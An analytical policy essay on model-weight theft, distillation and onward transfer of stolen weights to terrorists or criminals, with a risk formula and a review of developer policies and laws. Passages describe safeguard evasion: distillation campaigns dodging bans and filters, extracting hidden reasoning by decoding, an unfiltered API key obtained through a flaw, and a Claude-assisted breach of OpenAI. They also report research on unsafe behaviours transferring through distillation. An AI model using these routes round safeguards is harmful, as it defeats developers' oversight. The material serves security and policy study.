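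Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 9% and Melbourne 1% (treating each name as one token). The student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Training changes the student's weights slightly to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and repeats this token by token through a huge quantity of text.

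The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's, the divergence is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all tokens. It is about 0.23 in this example and would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. Trainers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that the student learns more from the unlikely options. With a typical setting, the teacher's 90%, 9% and 1% become about 70%, 22% and 7%.

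Customers of a commercial service usually see only the text, so their student learns that the teacher picked Canberra but not the probabilities it assigned to Sydney or Melbourne. The calculation then reduces to ordinary training on the teacher's answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A customer could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question hundreds of times, but that would be very expensive for information about one token.

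### What a thief can do that a customer can't

Someone who holds a model's weights can record the probability it assigns to every possible next token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training a student model on these probabilities takes less data than other kinds of distillation, and the trainer can run the original model, called the teacher, once and use the results to train many students. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) covers another method, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token.

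Distillation can be difficult in practice because the teacher and student may divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up, and because running a large teacher alongside the student takes a lot of memory. *DistilQwen2.5* (2025), a paper on small models based on Alibaba's Qwen, describes dealing with both problems by matching up the tokens and calculating the teacher's probabilities in advance. At least one large Chinese company therefore already knows how to distil a model whose weights it holds.

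A thief also avoids the developer's limits on the number of questions, account bans and filters for dangerous subjects. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, partly to make the answers less useful for training other models, but anyone running the weights can read the reasoning in full. A thief could even distil a model the developer had never offered to the public.

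The thief has to supply the computing power, but the cost need not be prohibitive. Anthropic linked 151 million exchanges with Claude to a campaign by Alibaba, the largest it has measured. Generating that many answers with a stolen model would cost about $1.5 million, assuming 2,000 tokens per answer and a price of half a cent per thousand tokens, RAND's upper estimate in 2024. Larger models and longer answers would cost more.

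### The accusations against Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, switched automatically to another supplier when one blocked them, and bought access through resellers that hid where the requests came from. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

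The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was publicly available before August 2025. DeepSeek kept updating one of the models it was supposedly training, so it may have distilled both, but later than the agencies say.

Anthropic published its own evidence the same month. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had described 16 million exchanges by three companies through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and gave totals for five of them:

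| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which secretly ran its own reselling service. Several of the companies wanted Claude's full reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek, for example, saved the coded reference that Claude returned in place of its reasoning, then got Claude to turn the reference back into text in a new session.

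These accusations all concern questions sent to a running service, not stolen weights. They show how much trouble companies will take to get a rival's abilities, which suggests they would be very interested in a stolen copy if their government offered one.

They are weaker evidence that the government directs the companies. The government could know about a campaign without controlling it, and one of Anthropic's findings is evidence against close control. Moonshot had been secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude, including surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military. A government supervising the operation would presumably not have wanted that footage to reach an American company.

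### How China and the companies replied

China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

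Moonshot had already denied in July that its model Kimi K3 was a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, attributed the model's performance to the company's own changes to the architecture. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026) also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had criticised K3's open release, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the idea that the company had trained K3 on Claude Fable 5 when only two weeks separated their launches. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes several outside experts who also found the accusation unsupported. The short interval is good evidence that Moonshot didn't train K3 from scratch on Fable 5's answers. But Moonshot could still have used those answers in the last stage of training, which can be much quicker,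 or used answers from older Claude models over a longer period.

Anthropic competes with all these companies, and the American and Chinese governments both have an interest in the dispute. But Anthropic's account is detailed, and the ministry's defence is partly that distillation is normal. Large-scale distillation probably took place, though how much it contributed to any particular model is far less certain.

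### Which dangerous abilities would survive?

In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model could give the student model dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject. Anthropic's explanation is that the student picks up general reasoning, which helps with almost any task. Anthropic gives no figures, so it is unclear how dangerous the students became.

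Kimi K3 may show the limits of distillation through a public service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. K3 made some progress but never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated 32-step break-in described earlier, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

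The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain this weakness. A model trained on another model's answers can learn to imitate good answers without learning to solve the hardest problems. Moonshot may also have had less computing power or cared less about hacking, so K3 alone can't show whether distillation is the cause.

The developer's filters may be another reason. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills, according to Anthropic, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it thought were weaker. GLM-5.3 became the most capable open-weight model for hacking. A company with stolen weights would avoid these filters and could ask the model about hacking or viruses directly. A model it distilled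 this way would probably keep more of the original's dangerous abilities than one distilled through a public service.

The student would still usually be weaker than the teacher, especially if the company made it smaller to save money. It might also lack obscure facts that never came up in training. Missing facts matter more for a weapons project that depends on specialist knowledge than for hacking, where the model can test its own work and try again.

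A company could try to leave dangerous material out of the student model's training data. That should reduce what the student knows, but it controls the student's behavior less reliably. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students picked up a teacher's unsafe habits from filtered data. In one setting, the rate of unsafe behavior rose by 34 percentage points, though results varied a lot between training runs. The habits were mainly destructive actions taken when instructions were ambiguous, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether knowledge of weapons would also transfer.

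### What safeguards would the new model have?

The developer's filters would not carry over to the student, just as they would not come with the stolen file. The student could learn to refuse harmful requests if it trained on examples of the teacher refusing, but a thief would probably have removed the teacher's refusals first. The releasing company would therefore have to add its own safeguards.

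Chinese companies add some safeguards to their models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when the testers used a well-known trick to get around its training. But it never refused the practical task of building an exploit. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. Just Security (2026) reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in CAISI's tests.

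CAISI treats such results as a minimum, because they measure only what someone can get by typing requests, without altering the weights. Better refusal training by the releasing company would slow a casual user but do little to stop a gang with a competent engineer.

### The dispute over open release

Anthropic opposes a general ban on open release, one possible remedy. In a July 2026 statement, it called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. It argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse them. It wanted governments to restrict chip sales to China, crack down on large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

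Testing would be the most relevant of these measures to a stolen model's descendant, because a test can detect dangerous abilities wherever they came from. Anthropic admits that testing would work only if China took part, but thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would also be at risk.

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft organised, argues for open release. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Meta and IBM, and 235 by August. Google and OpenAI signed but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers',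 that outsiders can find and fix problems in open models, and that closed models aren't safe by default because someone can steal them.

Anthropic doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

The argument about defenders is also weaker for a stolen model's descendant than for open models in general, because most American defenders could already pay to use the original. A free version would save them money and let them keep their data private, and it would help people in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. Criminals would gain more, because they would get similar abilities without the developer's controls. The signatories are right that keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee its safety, but the possibility of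 theft is at least as good a reason to guard the weights better as to release them.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a compromise in which developers release a model openly only after showing they can manage its risks. A model secretly trained on a stolen one could pass such a review if the reviewers tested it thoroughly and found it safe. In that case, the theft would have done little to help terrorists or criminals.

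### Would a thief state allow the release?

A descendant would be harder to recognise than the stolen file, because its weights would be different and a secret passphrase planted in the original might no longer work. But some traces could survive. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers gave a teacher model a hidden instruction and trained student models only on filtered lists of numbers the teacher had produced. They could still detect the instruction's effects in the students, and more training data could make these effects easier to find.

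Even a clear resemblance might not prove theft, because the company could say that it had distilled the developer's model through the public service, as many Chinese companies have already been accused of doing. This excuse would fail if the new model resembled one that the developer had never offered to the public. Anthropic, for instance, says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, so a model with Mythos 5's distinctive habits would be very suspicious.

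Accusations of ordinary distillation have not stopped open releases. On 22 July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5. Moonshot published K3's weights the following Monday, according to Froman and McGuire in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, and the Chinese government publicly defended the company. Proof that a state had broken into an American company would probably have more serious consequences.

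The state would also give up an advantage by releasing a descendant openly. Anthropic thinks the most dangerous Chinese model may be one trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services. A state that stole a frontier model for military and security use would have little reason to let foreign armies and companies download an equivalent. But China's government says it encourages open-source AI, and a popular free model helps a Chinese company win customers abroad.

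The state could satisfy both aims by keeping the stolen model for itself and letting a company release a weaker descendant later. The state could even give the company a collection of the model's answers without saying where they came from, which would keep the weights secret and limit how many people knew about the theft.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that companies relying on distillation were building on "fragile foundations", because American developers would get better at blocking them (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). A company with stolen weights would not have that weakness, but its copy would get older while it trained and tested a descendant. If free models would match the stolen one after seven months anyway, a descendant released after five months would give criminals and terrorists everywhere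 similar abilities two months early, while one released after eight would give them almost nothing new.

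## How much does the indirect route add to the risk?

A state that steals a model could give it away, lose it or employ someone who sells it. A criminal group might also steal the model directly from the developer. How much a developer should worry about the indirect route depends partly on how likely it is compared with direct theft. Nobody has good data on either, so any figure rests on guesses, but a simple formula helps to show which guesses matter.

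### The formula

For one frontier model and its exposure window, the calculation needs three probabilities:

- d is the chance that a non-state actor steals the weights from the developer within the window.
- s is the chance that a state steals them within the window.
- t is the chance that, if a state has stolen them, onward transfer follows before the window closes.

The weights stay out of non-state hands only if both routes fail. The direct route fails with probability 1 − d. The indirect route needs a state theft and then a transfer, so it succeeds with probability s × t and fails with probability 1 − s × t. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

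P = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − s × t)

Suppose that d is 2%, s is 50% and t is 5%. The indirect route then has a 2.5% chance of succeeding, and P is about 4.5%. Perfect protection against criminals would remove the direct route but leave the 2.5%, more than half of the original risk. If the developer instead halved d to 1% and cut s to 10%, P would fall to about 1.5%. Most of that improvement comes from cutting s, which alone would bring P down to about 2.5%, while halving d alone would only bring it to about 3.5%.

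All these values are assumptions, and those for d and t could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The results are therefore useful for comparing situations but not as forecasts.

### How likely must onward transfer be?

The two routes are equally likely to succeed when s × t = d, or t = d/s. With the values above, that is 2% / 50% = 4%. If t is higher, the non-state actor is more likely to get the model through a state than by stealing it.

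| Scenario | d | s | t | Indirect route alone | Both routes (P) | Break-even t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| Thief state guards its copy very well | 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Thief state is careless | 2% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 11.8% | 4% |
| Criminals can rob the developer easily | 20% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 22% | 40% |
| Developer stops nearly all criminals but not states | 0.2% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
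| Developer improves against both | 1% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 10% |

The conclusion depends mostly on d and t. The indirect route adds little risk if the state that stole the model guards its copy very well. It also adds little if criminals can easily steal the model directly from the developer, in which case the developer should deal with the criminals first. But as a developer gets better at stopping criminals, the indirect route accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk, even if states are no more likely to steal the model than before.

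An error in s matters less if the starting value is 50%, because the true value can be at most twice as high. But defences against states work by lowering s, so a developer deciding whether to pay for them needs to know by how much. In the starting scenario, cutting s from 50% to 10% lowers P by about two percentage points. If a gang with a copy would cause $5 billion of damage on average (another illustrative figure), that cut would prevent about $100 million of expected damage. If t is 0.5%, it would prevent only about $10 million.

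### How the answer changes with time

A fixed value for t hides how much depends on when the theft happens. If a state steals the model late in the exposure window, there is less time for the copy to reach anyone else while it is still valuable. One way to allow for this is to assume a constant transfer rate, r, per year. With w years left in the window, the chance of transfer is:

t = 1 − e^(−r × w)

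In the earlier example, a site had a 2% chance per year of losing its copy. Ten such sites would produce a rate of roughly 0.2 losses per year. At that rate, t is about 9.5% if six months remain and 4.9% if three months remain. With d at 2% and s at 50%, P would be about 6.7% for six months and 4.4% for three.

A shorter exposure window reduces the risk from the indirect route more than from the direct one, because both the theft and the later transfer must happen before the window closes. Suppose a state has an even chance of stealing the model during a nine-month window, and the transfer rate is again 0.2. The indirect route then has about a 4% chance of succeeding. If open-weight models caught up in half the time and the yearly rates of theft stayed the same, that chance would fall to about 1.1%, while a direct-route chance (d) of 2% would fall only to about 1%.

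The constant rate is probably too high just after the theft. The thief needs time to get the model running and send copies to other agencies, and a dishonest employee needs time to find a buyer. If no transfer could happen in the first four months, t would be about 3.3% instead of 9.5% for a model with six months of advantage left. In the earlier cases, the gap between spying and crime was about four months for the RA World attack and about ten for the Coruna iPhone kit. A ten-month delay would leave no chance of a transfer within a nine-month window. But a leak could happen on the first day, for example if the thieves' computers were badly protected.

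### What evidence is there on direct theft?

The value of d covers every group that might try to steal a model. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, twenty independent attempts would give a d of about 2%.

The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. Since then, outside hackers have gained much better AI tools.

Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, showed how much difference those tools can make. By their own account, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), they broke into OpenAI on 25 July 2026. They described the attack publicly in September. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) explains how they did it.

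The researchers first uploaded a specially made image to OpenAI's support forum. A flaw in the image-processing software let them take control of the forum's server. They then used a flaw in OpenAI's login system to get into the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including employees. One employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was connected to the company's private code. The researchers used it to propose a harmless change to an internal code repository, which proved they had got in.

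The researchers went from the first discovery to the repository in less than 72 hours, according to their post quoted in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 had found the image flaw but could not turn it into a reliable attack on the standard version of the forum software. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers used it to build a working attack overnight, Bradbury writes. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the researchers reported it and paid them $6,500.

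Bradbury does not report any access to model weights. The researchers deliberately avoided looking at sensitive information, so nobody knows how much further they could have gone. Access to internal code might help a thief learn a model's architecture or find out where the company keeps its weights. The thief would still have to reach the weights and copy hundreds of gigabytes or more without being stopped. The attack is therefore strong evidence that a small team can get inside a leading AI company, but much weaker evidence that it could steal a model.

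The researchers were also skilled specialists, so most criminals would probably have done worse. But a successful ransomware gang could hire people of similar ability and would not stop after proving that it had got in.

An earlier hacker also broke into OpenAI, though no theft of weights has been reported. The hacker reached the company's internal messages and obtained details about its technology, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI reportedly thought this was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. It told employees about the breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024. A direct theft of weights could stay secret for at least as long.

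Nobody has publicly reported a criminal group breaking into a leading developer and stealing its weights (the LLaMA and Mistral leaks needed no break-in). But the record is too short to rule out a fairly high value of d. If the chance of such a theft were 14% per company per year, there would still be about a 5% chance that five leading developers would all go four years without one. Over nine months, 14% a year is equivalent to a d of about 11%. The record is therefore consistent with the assumed 2%, but also with values several times higher, at which direct theft would be the larger problem unless t were high too.

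### What if the routes are not independent?

Poor security at the developer makes both direct theft and state theft more likely, so the two routes probably aren't independent. This makes little difference to P when the probabilities are small. With the starting values, P must be between 2.5%, the probability of the more likely route, and 4.5%, the sum of the two routes' probabilities. The formula's answer is close to the top of that range. The true figure would be somewhat lower if the same weaknesses usually let in both criminals and states.

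A link between state theft and onward transfer matters more. Suppose it is equally likely that AI tools will make breaking into computers easy everywhere or that defenders will keep up. In the first case, s is 90% and t is 9%, because the state that stole the model also struggles to protect its copy. In the second, s is 10% and t is 1%. The two values still average 50% and 5%, as they did at the start, but the indirect route's average chance of succeeding rises from 2.5% to 4.1%. Someone estimating t should therefore assume that a state has already stolen the model, and ask how good security would be in that world.

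### More than one thief

Several states might steal the same model. For independent thefts, the chance that the indirect route succeeds is one minus the product of (1 − s × t) for each state. In this invented example, the state most likely to steal the model is also the most careful with it:

| State | s | t | s × t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a major power with a disciplined spy agency | 50% | 2% | 1% |
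| B, a capable state that relies on contractors | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| C, a weaker state that arms proxies | 10% | 20% | 2% |

Together, States A, B and C create about a 5.9% chance that the model reaches terrorists or criminals by the indirect route. State A is the hardest to keep out but adds the least risk. A developer that could stop B and C but not A would cut the chance to 1%. So if less careful states are also easier to stop, a developer worried about non-state misuse could benefit a lot from defences that the strongest states can still defeat. It would benefit less if A sold or gave its copy to B or C.

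Criminals may also be able to choose between several developers' models. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models and each has a P of 4.5%. The chance that a non-state actor gets at least one is then about 13%. If one company lowered its own P to 1.5%, that chance would fall only to about 10%. A developer can control the risk from its own model, but the public benefits much less if its competitors don't improve too.

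### Recipients who can't use the file

Some recipients would have the file but lack a suitable server, working code or anyone who could set the model up. The estimate can account for this by multiplying the probability of each route by the chance that the recipient gets the model working within the window. A group skilled enough to steal weights from an AI company can probably run them, so 90% might be reasonable for the direct route. If the figure for the indirect route were 50%, the chance that a non-state actor ends up with a working model would fall from 4.5% to about 3%, and the break-even value of t would rise from 4% to 7.2%.

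The chance that terrorists or criminals could use a stolen model depends on how they get it. A proxy would probably get the model working with its patron's help, but a thief who copied a hard drive without knowing what was on it might not. If someone published the weights, so many people would have them that at least one dangerous group could probably use them.

### Getting the model's help without its weights

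A criminal may not need the weights. CBS News reports that federal officials and security experts worried about Anthropic's Mythos falling into the wrong hands. That could happen through an ordinary account, a stolen password or a job that gives someone access to the model. A customer might also find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards.

For example, Anthropic left contractor conversations unfiltered for eleven months. About 50,000 people had this access, according to The Next Web. Many of the outside companies that vetted them could not have screened out even the less capable people seeking chemical or biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have alerted staff. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of these companies, such as testing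 the model with harmful requests.

Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search could have missed something, and Anthropic says that discovering the lapse makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. But the review is fairly good evidence that the lapse did little or no harm, perhaps because few people knew the filters were missing.

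In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological questions, but nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

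To include these routes in the formula, let a be the chance that a non-state actor gets equally useful help without anyone stealing model weights. If this chance is independent of the other routes, the indirect route adds (1 − a)(1 − d) × s × t to the total risk. With the starting values, it adds about 2.5 percentage points if a is zero, 1.2 if a is 50% and 0.25 if a is 90%.

For hacking, a may be high. Hacktron's researchers built their attack with a model Anthropic sells to the public. Criminals can also use open-weight models, which Semafor describes as nearly as capable as the best commercial ones. The estimates discussed earlier put them several months behind in hacking, but many crimes don't require the best model.

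For biological weapons, *a* is probably lower, because someone would need many answers over weeks or months without the developer noticing. The eleven-month lapse shows that this is possible, since it lasted longer than the nine-month exposure window in the examples above. Fixing a setting like that costs far less than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, so a developer should look for similar mistakes first. Fixing them would lower *a*, and stolen copies would then account for more of the remaining risk.

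## Do company policies and laws require protection against states in order to stop non-state misuse?

Leading developers publish safety policies that require stronger security for the weights of more dangerous models. Most policies set the level of security according to who would misuse the model and whether they could steal it. None of the main policies explicitly mentions the transfer of stolen weights from a state to terrorists or criminals, though some define what security must achieve broadly enough to cover it.

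### Anthropic's 2025 standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) matched thresholds of dangerous ability to required protections. The lower weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needed ASL-3 security, which had to protect the weights from criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once with familiar methods. The higher threshold was the ability to substantially help a state's own weapons programme. Anthropic expected this to require the next level, ASL-4, and described ASL-4 security as protection against theft by states.

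The ASL-3 standard left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also left out about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, which could build new attacks from software flaws nobody else knew about. Anthropic excluded both groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

That reason covers only what the thief would do with the model. A government with its own weapons laboratories gains little from help aimed at a science graduate, but a terrorist who got hold of the government's copy might gain a lot. The reason is also doubtful for the ten non-state groups, because expert hackers don't necessarily know how to grow viruses and could need a model's help with biology.

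Version 2.2 also narrowed the protection against Anthropic's own staff. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Among staff, ASL-3 therefore covered only those who had no such access and could not request it.

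Anthropic explained in the policy's change log that the danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably on many different requests, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

If one person in a million would try to make such a weapon, a jailbreak known to ten million people would reach about ten of them, while a stolen copy used by fifty people in a spy agency would almost certainly reach none. But this argument works only if the copy stays with a few people. If it ended up online, it could reach as many people as the jailbreak, and Anthropic could not fix it.

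In the same month, Anthropic itself warned in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that stolen weights would allow "persistent and unfettered access", which a long weapons project needs.

### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally.

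| What the model can do | Weight security recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use |
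| Automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields, including AI | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious security research, and complete logs of critical AI development work |

The second row comes closest to requiring protection against states to prevent misuse by others. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model might let such a team cause a disaster as bad as COVID-19 or worse without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A rich terrorist organisation could fit that description, and SL4 would mean stopping many state attacks. But Anthropic ties the level to the strongest plausible attackers and doesn't mention that a state might pass the model on.

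For known weapons, Anthropic's stated goal is broader than the measures it suggests. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via theft of model weights". The policy does not specify who commits the theft, so on a plain reading the argument has to cover a case where a state steals a model and a small terrorist cell uses the copy. But the only precautions Anthropic suggests, such as central control of software updates and third-party applications, are against opportunistic thieves, so a developer could take all of them and still be unable to make the argument.

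Another part of the policy does not account well for onward transfer. Anthropic says that organisations bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. That makes sense if the worry is how another organisation would use the model, but less so if it might lose its copy, unless the regime also required everyone to guard their weights closely.

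In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Its own recommendations therefore now call for frontier developers in its position to have security of roughly SL4, for reasons unrelated to gangs or terrorists. In August, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for new weapons, so the weapons rows alone called only for precautions against opportunistic theft.

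### What the August 2026 risk report adds

The security appendix of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten main controls, including limits on how fast data can leave, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hourly logins for staff with special privileges. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six, so outsiders can't tell how complete the protection is.

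Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons. It is renting computing power from more suppliers, whose security varies. Its models are improving faster than its defences. It is also making its models harder to exploit in easier ways, through stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. If this is right, stopping the distillation campaigns that American officials blame on Chinese companies could increase the chance that a state steals the weights.

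Mowshowitz complained in August that Anthropic's weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3", although its models had become far more capable since it adopted that standard in May 2025. He was right that the standard had not changed, but Anthropic's defences could have improved a good deal without meeting the next standard.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels directly. It recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for a model that could give people with few resources significant help with weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. The highest level is again for the models that rival states would most want.

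Google's recommendation of SL2 for weapons is lower than RAND's framework would suggest even for preventing direct theft by terrorists or criminals, because stopping well-resourced terrorists and major criminal gangs takes SL3. Google's actual security may be much better than its recommendation. But a developer that did only what Google recommends would be relying on terrorists lacking the hacking skills to steal its models. Google's reasoning also leaves out the risk that a state could steal a model and pass it on.

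OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, doesn't use RAND's levels. A model that could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat counts as "High" capability, and OpenAI must protect it with security controls that meet its own High standard. That standard includes access controls, software supply chain protection, monitoring and audits, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping any particular state. For the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. This framework, too, doesn't mention onward transfer, though OpenAI could include it when analysing threats.

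### Laws and voluntary codes

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This includes foreign spy agencies, but the law does not specify how strong the protection must be. A company can comply while stating publicly, as Anthropic does, that it does not defend against the best state hackers.

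The law's incident-reporting rules are also poorly suited to onward transfer. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a company discovered that a state had copied its model, it might have no duty under that provision to tell California until somebody was hurt, and by then the copy could have spread.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a wider definition in recommendations meant mainly for the US federal government. It would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, which the developer would have to report within 15 days of discovery. A prompt report would give intelligence agencies a chance to look for buyers and warn the operators of vulnerable systems before the stolen copy spread.

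The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". A company that expects a state to try to steal its model would seem to have to include that state, even if the company isn't worried about what the state would do with the copy. But the code leaves companies a lot of room to decide which attackers they expect.

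The code also exempts a model from these security duties if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This is sensible for non-state misuse, because the exposure window has usually closed by then. But the exemption could be a mistake for a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at biology.

The accord that leading American developers signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. According to Reuters, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these steps commits a company to a particular level of security for its model weights, though the new standards could set one. The auditors could at least check whether a company's security is as good as it claims.

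| Policy or law | Protection required or recommended against weapons misuse | Onward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stop non-state thieves and untargeted state attacks | Absent |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Stop opportunistic theft for known weapons; roughly SL4 for new ones | Implied by the wording of the goal |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Roughly SL2 | Absent |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI's own High standard | Absent |
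| EU Code of Practice | Stop the attackers named in the company's security goal | Implied if the company expects state theft |
| California's SB 53 | Describe the protection and follow the description | Absent |
| White House accord | No particular level in the steps announced | Absent from those steps |

### The case that SL3 is enough

People who think SL3 is enough to prevent misuse can accept that states will sometimes steal models. They argue that these thefts add little risk to the public from terrorists and criminals, because a state has strong reasons to keep its copy to itself and free models soon catch up. They can add that someone seeking help with a weapon has easier options than waiting for a stolen model to leak from a spy agency. Money spent on better filters or customer checks might therefore prevent more harm than money spent on stopping spies.

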